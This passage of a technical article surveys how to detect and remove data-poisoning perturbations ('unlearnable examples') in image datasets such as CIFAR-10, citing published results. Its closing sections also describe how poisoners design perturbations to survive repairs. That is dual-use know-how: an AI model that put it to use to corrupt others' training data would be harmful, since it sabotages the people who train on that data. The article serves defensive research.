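3. Measure its accuracy on trusted images of the same classes.
4. Treat a large gap between the two figures as a sign of poisoning.

A classifier trained on clean digits would be accurate on both the suspect and the trusted images, so clean digits would not cause a false alarm. If the digits carried planted patterns, accuracy would stay high on the suspect images but could fall sharply on the trusted ones. Testing on unseen images also solves the problem with large pictures, because a classifier that has only memorised its training labels does badly on new images from either source.

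With a larger trusted set, the trainer can also compare how well a linear classifier fits the trusted and suspect datasets. Both sets must have the same number of images in each class, because smaller sets are easier to fit. A linear classifier can almost certainly separate any 3,073 images of CIFAR-10's size, even if they aren't poisoned.

This comparison could catch several cases that the fixed threshold misses. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues measured linear fit rates for error-maximising and robust error-minimising noise that were far below the 70% threshold but about six and nine points above the clean rate, respectively. On CIFAR-10, a pattern of 16 regions with a budget of only 1/255 gave 67.85%, just under the threshold but 21 points above the clean rate.

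Differences of this size are meaningful only if the trainer fits both datasets in the same way. Published linear fit rates for clean CIFAR-10 differ by up to seven points, so training settings alone can shift the result by that much. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times with fixed settings, the standard deviation was only 0.02 points. The main uncertainty would come from the images, because trusted photographs from another source may be a few points easier or harder to classify for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

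*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Warren, 2025) defines poisoning mathematically, proves that effective poisoning can be effectively detected, and proposes a method called the Conformal Separability Test. The intuition is that training on two datasets with the same distribution would give equally good models on average, so an effective attack must change the distribution. But the change may not appear in a particular measurement. For example, the linear fit rate is practically the same for autoregressive images as for clean ones.

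### Poisoned data that pass

The linear test therefore fails to detect autoregressive noise, with or without a trusted baseline. Hapuarachchi and Xiong conclude that an unauthorised user cannot detect it through linear separability, but other tests did detect it. The two-layer network fitted 96.75% of the autoregressive images, and both brightness shifts also flagged them.

Data altered by contrastive poisoning passes both simple-network tests, scoring within a point of clean data. Only the deep network in the brightness test detects the poisoning. A trainer who measured only the linear fit rate, which takes the least compute of these measurements, would miss both attacks.

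A poisoner who knows about the tests could also design perturbations to pass them. The 30 poisoned versions come from attacks that did not have to evade these tests, so detection rates may be lower for future attacks.

### The disagreement over neural tangent attacks

Published measurements differ on how well a linear classifier fits images poisoned by the neural tangent attack. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported that it fitted only 31.48% of them, the lowest figure for any attack they tested and 22 points below their figure for clean images. Zhu and colleagues measured 97.39%, and in 2026 Hapuarachchi and Xiong measured 99.79%.

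High linear fit rates are more convincing than low ones because a measured rate is only a lower bound on how well a linear classifier can fit the data. A rate of 99.79% shows that that copy of the data is almost linearly separable, while a rate of 31.48% shows only that a particular training run didn't find a better classifier.

Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations added to different images in the same class. It averaged 0.78 for the neural tangent attack, 0.12 for sample-wise error-minimising noise and 0.001 for autoregressive noise. The neural tangent attack therefore comes close to adding one fixed pattern per class, which is the easiest case for a linear classifier to separate.

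A second experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their own low figure. They trained a linear classifier on neural tangent images and removed the directions it had learned. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images scored 82.21% on clean images, up from 40.78%. The linear classifier had evidently learned most of what had lowered the accuracy.

The cause of the low figure is unknown. Ten runs agreed to within a few hundredths of a point, so it isn't random variation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left the neural tangent attack out of their gallery of sample images because of the order of the data in the public release, which may be a clue. If some images had been paired with the wrong labels, the linear fit rate would fall, but they do not report such an error. The copies of the data may also differ. A ResNet-18 trained on neural tangent images scored 40.78%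 on clean images in their experiments and 11.23% in those of Zhu and colleagues.

### Partly altered datasets

If a share α of the images carries a pattern, a network in the brightness test can classify nearly all of those images correctly. Suppose that it classifies a fraction *c* of the clean ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is then about

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,c$$

With *c* = 0.49, the value for fully clean CIFAR-10, the result passes 70% when about 41% of the images carry the pattern. Zhu and colleagues ran this test with the darkening shift.

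| Share altered | Random, class-wise | 16 regions, class-wise | Error-minimising, sample-wise | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0% | 99.98% | 97.85% | 99.10% |
| 80% | 86.24% | 87.15% | 85.06% | 86.71% |
| 60% | 77.53% | 78.77% | 73.66% | 73.06% |
| 40% | 65.92% | 70.53% | 71.59% | 60.92% |
| 20% | 53.07% | 57.90% | 70.73% | 51.52% |

Most of the results are a few points below the estimate. All four attacks exceed the threshold when they alter 60% of the images, but only two do at 40%. Sample-wise error-minimising noise is an exception. It gives 70.73% when it alters only 20% of the images, while the formula predicts about 59%. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

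The overall accuracy would also not reveal an attack on one class out of ten, since by the same formula it would be only about 54%. A trainer could find the altered class by calculating the accuracy for each class separately, because that class would score close to 100% and the others about half that.

### Can backdoor detectors help?

Many defences against backdoors look for a minority of odd samples within a class. Spectral signatures, for example, finds the direction along which a class's network features vary most and removes the images that lie farthest out along it. Activation clustering sorts each class's features into groups and treats a suspicious group as poisoned. Both methods rely on differences between altered and normal images with the same label.

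A simple model shows what happens to that contrast. Suppose that a share α of a class carries the same perturbation δ, whatever the photographs show. If the clean images have covariance Σ, the covariance of the mixed class is

$$\Sigma' = \Sigma + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\delta\delta^{\mathsf T}$$

The second term is the extra variation between altered and unaltered images. It is largest when half the images are altered and zero when all of them are, because then every image has moved by the same amount and none stands out. The formula also gives the same result for α and 1 − α. If 90% of the images are altered, the clean images are the unusual minority, and the detector may remove them instead.

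The formula is exact for pixel values and class-wise patterns. Backdoor detectors usually examine network features, which can respond differently to the same pattern in different photographs, and sample-wise perturbations add some further variation. But a detector that assumes only a minority of examples are poisoned still has no reliable reference group within a fully poisoned class. The classes in a fully poisoned dataset are unusually easy to separate, and the simple-network test measures this.

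Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, tested two other backdoor detectors on partly altered datasets. One of them, Deep k-NN, compares each image's features with those of its nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, it sorted 69.9% of the images correctly when 40% were altered and 74.4% when 60% were, but only 43.2% when 80% were. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 90.3% with 60% of the images altered to 42.3% with 80% altered. These drops suggest that the method may fail once clean images are clearly in the minority.

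TeCo applies different kinds of corruption to an image, such as blur or noise, and checks whether the model's prediction changes at a similar severity for each. It performed no better than chance at detecting the perturbations studied here. Yu, Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because a backdoor trigger switches the prediction from one class to another, whereas these perturbations need not change it.

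### Finding the altered images in a mixed dataset

Iterative filtering, the method that Yu, Zheng and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that networks usually learn planted patterns faster than they learn to recognise objects. It needs no trusted images:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves, and train a network on one half for a short time.
2. Test it on the other half. Treat each misclassified image as clean, and move it to a new class, so that a cat becomes a "clean cat".
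3. Repeat with new random splits. The network now also learns the new classes, which draw in more of the clean images.
4. After several rounds, train a fresh network on the images that have stayed in their original classes. If it classifies any of the moved images correctly, return them to their original classes.
5. Stop when a round moves fewer than 2% of the images. Those still in their original classes count as altered.

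The extra classes matter most. Removing them raised the average of the error rates on clean and altered images from 4.5% to 11.1% for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10.

The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that the method correctly labelled as clean or altered. The last row gives the score for giving every image the same label, using whichever label scores higher.

| Attack | 20% altered | 40% altered | 60% altered | 80% altered |
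|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 83.3% | 88.9% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 91.1% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic patches | 79.3% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| Robust error-minimising | 79.4% | 82.2% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Autoregressive | 78.7% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 82.4% |
| Same answer for every image | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The method works well for most attacks when at least 60% of the images are altered. When only 20% are altered, its accuracy for three of the five attacks is slightly below what a trainer would get by calling every image clean. It does better on the 100-class ImageNet subset, where it sorted 88.8% to 93.0% of the images correctly with 20% altered, though Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested only three attacks there.

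Detection fails most clearly on autoregressive noise. Yu, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the noise's complexity and lack of linear separability. A more specific reason may be that networks are slow to switch from using the photographs to using this noise, as gradient measurements by Liu and colleagues showed. A method that stops training early would then find little difference between altered and clean images.

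Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested datasets in which 20% to 80% of the images were altered, so it is unclear how many images iterative filtering would wrongly flag in a dataset with no altered images. It therefore makes sense for a trainer to run one of the whole-dataset tests first.

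## Can the planted directions be removed or made harmless?

Trainers can usually undo most of the damage. If a whole class shares one pattern, a linear classifier can find it and the trainer can subtract it. Removing noise that differs from image to image requires slower or less precise methods. Repairs can also lower accuracy, so a trainer who applies one to clean data may end up with a worse model.

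### Projecting the pattern away

In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose a repair called orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix *W* with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one for each class.
2. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of *W*, and make them the columns of a matrix *Q*. A standard procedure called QR decomposition does this.
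3. Remove from every image *x* the part that lies along these vectors:

$$x_r = (I - QQ^{\mathsf T})\,x$$

4. Train the deep network on the resulting images.

In step 3, *Q*ᵀ*x* gives the image's position along each of the ten directions. Multiplying by *Q* turns those positions back into an image, which the trainer subtracts from *x*.

Suppose an image has only three pixel values and there are two classes. The classifier's weights for the two classes point in opposite directions, so they span a single direction, say *q* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The poisoner has moved class A by 0.1 along *q* and class B by −0.1. A photograph with values (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) therefore becomes (0.56, 0.58, 0.2) if it belongs to class A and (0.44, 0.42, 0.2) if it belongs to class B. Its position along *q* is 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Projection gives

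$$(0.56,\,0.58,\,0.2) - 0.8\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) = (0.08,\,-0.06,\,0.2)$$

$$(0.44,\,0.42,\,0.2) - 0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) = (0.08,\,-0.06,\,0.2)$$

The projection has made the two versions identical, so the pattern is gone. But it has also erased the original photograph's position of 0.7 along *q*.

The repair depends on finding the right direction. If the classifier had put all its weight on the second pixel, projection would have set that pixel to zero and left the first at 0.56 in class A and 0.44 in class B, so the classes would still be separable. This may be why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that training the linear classifier for more than 20 epochs often made the repair worse. They suspect overfitting. Another possible cause is that the weights concentrate, as training continues, on the parts of the pattern where photographs vary least and no longer match the whole pattern.

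The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their experiments. The adversarial training used a budget of 8/255.

| Training images | No repair | Orthogonal projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 90.16% | 87.16% |
| Random, class-wise | 10.03% | 90.37% | 86.36% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 89.98% | 85.56% |
| Synthetic patches | 25.75% | 87.99% | 86.18% |
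| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35% | 87.94% | 11.77% |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 82.21% | 84.85% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 65.17% | 85.64% |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.86% | 25.83% | 87.07% |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 7.96% | 14.74% | 85.32% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 13.03% | 84.09% |

Projection works as well on images poisoned with class-wise patterns as it does on clean images. Synthetic patches differ between images, but patches in the same class share a large component that projection can remove.

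Most sample-wise noise has a smaller common part. The average cosine similarity between perturbations in a class is roughly the share of their squared length that lies in a common pattern. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, neural tangent noise has by far the largest share, followed by sample-wise error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise and autoregressive noise. Accuracy after projection falls in the same order, because ten directions cannot contain the parts of 50,000 different perturbations that lie outside the common patterns.

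For the last three attacks in the table, the linear classifier's weights looked much like those learned from clean photographs. Projection therefore removed natural features and left most of the noise. The result depends somewhat on the network, since a vision transformer trained on projected autoregressive images improved from 17.13% to 35.11%.

### What projection takes from the photographs

Projection removes up to one dimension per class. On clean CIFAR-10, removing ten of the 3,072 dimensions lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. On clean CIFAR-100, removing 100 dimensions lowers accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%.

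These 100 dimensions are only 3% of the total, so the damage must depend on which dimensions are removed. A linear classifier trained on clean images finds the directions that best distinguish the natural classes, and projection then deletes them. On poisoned images, the classifier mostly finds the planted patterns instead. Accuracy after projection was 51.23% for CIFAR-100 with random class patterns and 41.83% with class-wise error-minimising noise, both well above the result for clean images. It therefore makes sense to test a dataset for poisoning before projecting it.

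Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that subtracting each class's average image left accuracy at only 13.05% for synthetic patches and 12.62% for the one-pixel shortcut. The trainer also can't apply this subtraction to a new image, because its class is unknown.

### Why adversarial training helps

Adversarial training leaves the patterns in the images but makes them unreliable. Let σᵢ be the change that the trainer adds to image *i*, and ρ the trainer's budget. If that budget is at least as large as the poisoner's, one of the available choices is σᵢ = −δᵢ, which restores the original photograph. The network's loss on the original therefore cannot exceed the worst loss the trainer could find:

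$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\sigma_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\sigma_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Lowering the right-hand side forces down the loss on clean images the trainer has never seen. Zhu and colleagues cite a version of this guarantee for whole distributions of images, which Tao and colleagues proved in 2021.

The guarantee doesn't help much when ρ is large, because the right-hand side stays high. When Liu and colleagues used adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 2/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy from 88.31% to 60.15%. Searching for σ with ten gradient steps per image also makes each training step take roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

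### How large must the trainer's budget be?

A trainer who perturbs the images may be able to make the planted directions harmless with a smaller budget than the poisoner's. Suppose two classes have random patterns of ±ε, and the trainer can change each pixel value by up to ρ. Only the pixel values where the patterns differ help to tell the classes apart. At each of these, the pattern adds 2ε² to the correct class's lead over the other, and the trainer's perturbation can remove at most 2ερ. The trainer can therefore cancel up to a fraction ρ/ε of the planted lead, which is a quarter if the poisoner's budget is four times the trainer's.

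Zhu and colleagues turn this into a criterion for *N* images with *d* pixel values in *C* classes. If

$$e^{-d\rho^2/8} + e^{-d/50}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2NC}$$

then some set of class patterns, with a budget of at most 4ρ, keeps the images linearly separable whatever perturbations of up to ρ the trainer adds.

The condition ensures that the rest of the planted lead outweighs the photographs' own contribution to the scores. It fails for CIFAR-10 at normal budgets. With 50,000 images and ten classes, ρ would need to be at least 48/255, which would put the poisoner's budget at about 193/255, three-quarters of the full range of pixel values. With ρ at 2/255 and the poisoner's budget at 8/255, each image would need about 1.8 million pixel values, roughly a 774 × 774 colour photograph.

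A second theorem in the same paper depends on the difference between the budgets instead of their ratio. If patterns of size ε₀, used as a classifier's weights, classify all the poisoned images correctly, then patterns of size ε₀ + ρ keep the images separable against a training budget of ρ. In the experiment with an untrained classifier, random patterns of 8/255 came close to meeting this condition on CIFAR-10. Patterns of 16/255 should therefore nearly withstand a training budget of 8/255, even though the ratio is only two. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which adversarial training at 8/255 failed against a poison of 16/255.

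Both theorems show that a linear classifier could still use suitable patterns, but they don't show that a deep network would use them. The next table gives the results of ten-step adversarial training, without augmentation, on CIFAR-10 images poisoned at 8/255.

| Trainer's budget | 16 regions, class-wise | Error-minimising, sample-wise | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.86% | 10.09% | 25.30% |
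| 2/255 | 29.57% | 10.13% | 28.50% |
| 3/255 | 50.09% | 18.64% | 33.74% |
| 4/255 | 72.13% | 69.92% | 46.01% |
| 6/255 | 77.03% | 76.53% | 76.69% |
| 8/255 | 72.65% | 72.13% | 72.19% |
| 16/255 | 62.78% | 61.70% | 53.34% |

Training fails at 2/255, where the ratio is four, even though the theorem's condition does not hold. Separability alone does not explain the results at 4/255, however. By the argument above, the region patterns should still separate the classes about as well as patterns of 4/255 do without adversarial training. Patterns of that size have a linear fit rate of 98.32%, yet the network trained at 4/255 reaches 72.13% accuracy on clean images. A pattern can apparently stay almost linearly separable during adversarial training without dominating what the network learns.

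### Two hard cases for adversarial training

The linear-surrogate attack of 2026 loses most of its effect under adversarial training. At 4/255, models trained on poisoned images reach 83.36% accuracy, against 86.41% for clean images, and at 8/255 and 16/255 the difference is within two points. Liu and colleagues still regard the result as a practical success for the poisoner because adversarial training takes much longer, but that argument is weaker if the trainer has a repair that needs less compute.

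Adversarial training fails much more clearly against the one-pixel shortcut. In the VGG-19 test mentioned earlier, Hapuarachchi and Xiong got 12.20% accuracy on this attack, compared with 85.84% on synthetic patches. The trainer can change the planted pixel by only a few steps on the 256-level scale, but the poisoner may have changed it from black to white. Adversarial training may even make the network rely more on that pixel, because the trainer's perturbations disturb natural features more than they disturb the pixel. Projection handles the same attack easily, since the linear classifier's weights show where the planted pixels are.

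### JPEG compression

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, usually more heavily for fine patterns. Lower quality settings increase the rounding, which tends to remove faint, fine noise.

Liu and colleagues compressed poisoned CIFAR-10 images at nine quality settings and trained ResNet-18 on them. The table gives clean test accuracy for five of the settings.

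| Attack | Quality 90 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.99% | 89.74% | 87.87% | 87.67% | 83.90% |
| Synthetic patches | 26.17% | 29.94% | 34.72% | 40.20% | 79.34% |
| Linear surrogate | 35.26% | 41.55% | 50.87% | 58.37% | 76.71% |
| Error-minimising | 25.75% | 44.15% | 55.12% | 70.94% | 80.94% |
| Neural tangent | 41.57% | 53.70% | 63.48% | 67.31% | 74.64% |
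| Error-maximising, targeted | 20.10% | 64.80% | 78.69% | 84.01% | 83.14% |
| Robust error-minimising | 67.21% | 81.64% | 82.85% | 83.56% | 82.79% |
| Autoregressive | 53.53% | 79.61% | 86.53% | 87.64% | 83.35% |

Patches and linear-surrogate noise remain the most effective attacks after moderate JPEG compression, and Liu and colleagues suggest that linear separability makes an attack more robust. The other results are broadly consistent with this. At quality 50, accuracy is below 65% for the four attacks whose images are almost fully separable by most measurements, and above 78% for the other three. Coarseness could also explain part of the difference, since JPEG preserves coarse structure best and the patches are 8 pixels wide.

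Compression at quality 10 also removes most of the separable attacks' effect. Accuracy reaches 79.34% for patches and 76.71% for the linear surrogate. But it lowers accuracy on clean data from 91.45% to 83.90%.

### Noise from a simple network

Simple networks can detect most planted patterns, and Zhu and colleagues use the same fact to weaken them:

1. Train a two-layer network on the poisoned images with adversarial training.
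2. Fix its weights, and compute a small perturbation for each image that raises this network's loss.
3. Add the perturbations to the images once.
4. Train a deep network on the results, with the same strong augmentation that defeated the two-layer detection test.

The computationally intensive search for perturbations now involves only the small network. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took about 80 minutes, compared with 270 for full adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it took 80 minutes instead of 480.

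| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No repair | Noise only | Augmentation only | Both | Best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 regions, class-wise | 19.86% | 56.35% | 77.20% | 93.51% | 85.78% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 10.09% | 10.72% | 75.62% | 88.01% | 84.00% |
| Neural tangent | 11.23% | 17.96% | 78.48% | 89.00% | 84.19% |
| Autoregressive | 17.18% | 14.57% | 75.81% | 80.20% | 85.25% |
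| Robust error-minimising | 25.30% | 25.69% | 79.21% | 79.28% | 81.06% |
| Error-maximising | 7.19% | 28.74% | 56.96% | 61.19% | 84.75% |

The noise alone does little against most of these attacks. One likely reason is that fixed noise computed from the labels can act as a new planted pattern, much like an error-maximising attack. Strong augmentation accounts for most of the improvement, and adding the noise raises accuracy by more than ten further points for the first three attacks. The gains are larger on CIFAR-100, where the combination reached 71.56% against error-minimising noise, compared with 52.23% for adversarial training.

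The defence is weak against error-maximising noise. This poison already moves each image away from its true class, so the defence's noise, which also raises the loss, partly reinforces it. When Zhu and colleagues reversed the sign of the defence's noise so that it lowered the small network's loss, accuracy rose from 61.19% to 74.36%. To choose the right sign, the trainer would need to know which kind of attack the poisoner had used.

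### Purification by a rate-limited autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. In *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that limiting how much information the code carries removes planted patterns more selectively than JPEG compression does. At the same reconstruction quality, networks trained on the autoencoder's output were more accurate on clean images than networks trained on JPEG-compressed images.

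In a variational autoencoder, the code *z* is random, and the information limit works by keeping its distribution close to a standard Gaussian. The basic loss is

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(\text{KL}(z,\ \mathcal N(0,I)),\ \kappa\big)$$

where *x̂* is the reconstruction, λ sets the weight of the second term, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures the distance from the Gaussian. The penalty stops falling once the divergence reaches the target κ, so a smaller κ means a tighter limit.

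The theory in the paper explains why this limit affects planted patterns more than natural features. Suppose that a feature has class averages of ±*m* and a standard deviation of *s* within each class, and let *r* = *m*/*s*. After rescaling to unit variance, its divergence from a standard Gaussian grows with *r* and lies between

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$$

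In the earlier two-feature example, *r* was 6.96 for the planted feature and 0.5 for the natural one. The planted feature's divergence is therefore between 1.26 and 1.95, while the natural feature's is at most 0.11. A tight limit forces the autoencoder to distort the planted feature and can leave the natural one intact. The perturbations' small size probably matters too. In the earlier illustration, they make up less than 2% of an image's squared variation, so an autoencoder with little capacity reduces its reconstruction error more by reproducing other content.

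A tight limit also blurs the photographs, so Yu, Wang and colleagues use two stages. They add a second decoder that predicts the perturbation from the image's code and a learned vector for its class. They train this decoder to match the residual *x* − *x̂*, which contains most of the pattern.

1. Train the autoencoder with a tight limit, and subtract the predicted perturbation from each image.
2. Train it again on the results with a looser limit, and subtract the new prediction.
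3. Pass the images through the second autoencoder once more, and keep the reconstructions.

The stages deal with different attacks. Without the first stage, subtraction, accuracy fell from 91.20% to 66.76% for synthetic patches and from 88.95% to 51.71% for the one-pixel shortcut, but it barely changed for autoregressive noise. Without the second stage, reconstruction, accuracy was 93.47% for patches but 11.49% for autoregressive noise. Subtraction evidently works well for patterns that a class vector can describe, and reconstruction removes noise that varies more.

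A trainer could also use the second decoder to poison other images. Yu, Wang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise and used the autoencoder to predict perturbations for the rest. A network trained on the resulting dataset had 10.09% accuracy.

### Choosing a repair

Yu, Wang and colleagues compared several repairs on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and eight attacks. They combined projection with strong augmentation. Another repair, a diffusion method, adds random noise to each image and then removes it with a generative model trained on clean images.

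| Repair | What the trainer needs | Main extra computation | Accuracy on clean data | Average over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.57% | 15.69% |
| Projection with augmentation | A pattern shared within each class | One linear classifier | 86.78% | 63.19% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | A limit on the size of the changes | Several gradient steps per update | 85.17% | 74.68% |
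| JPEG | No details of the attack | Compressing each image once | 85.47% | 82.64% |
| Diffusion | Clean images, or a model trained on them | Training and running the model | 89.61% | 84.67% |
| Two-stage autoencoder | Labels and the rough size of the changes | Training two autoencoders | 93.29% | 90.01% |

The averages depend on the choice of attacks. Adversarial training scored 9.48% on the one-pixel shortcut but averaged about 84% on the other seven attacks. The autoencoder has the best average and lowers accuracy on clean data the least. But it needs suitable information limits, which Yu, Wang and colleagues chose by assuming the perturbations were the usual size.

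The autoencoder restores less of the lost accuracy when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy after purification was 66.20%, compared with 77.61% for clean training. Purifying clean images also lowered accuracy, to 70.72%. On the ImageNet subset, average accuracy after purification was 75.00%, about four points below clean training.

Repairing a mostly clean dataset can give lower accuracy than leaving the poison in. Yu, Wang and colleagues used JPEG compression on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the images poisoned, and got about 85% accuracy for all seven attacks they tested. Liu and colleagues got 91% to 92% without any repair when the same share of images was poisoned.

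### Attacks built to survive repair

A poisoner who expects a particular repair can design the perturbation to withstand it. Robust error-minimising noise is designed to withstand adversarial training, and Cai and colleagues' attack spreads its perturbation across coarse and fine detail to survive filtering. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe two more designs that withstand adversarial training better than neural tangent noise does. Stable error-minimising noise is trained against random changes instead of the worst-case changes used for the robust version. Enhanced unlearnable examples combine filters with changes to single pixels.

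Combining attacks can defeat both adversarial training and projection. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the one-pixel shortcut together with error-minimising noise, accuracy was 12.22% with adversarial training and 39.43% with projection. Making the perturbation larger is less effective against the autoencoder. Yu, Wang and colleagues doubled the pixel budget to 16/255 for four attacks and raised the Euclidean limit for synthetic patches to 4, and the average accuracy after purification was still 87.63%.

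Trainers can also adapt, and they have more time to do so, because a poisoned image must withstand defences developed after its release. Robust error-minimising noise appeared in 2022, and a year later Sandoval-Segura and colleagues overcame it by changing the settings of adversarial training.
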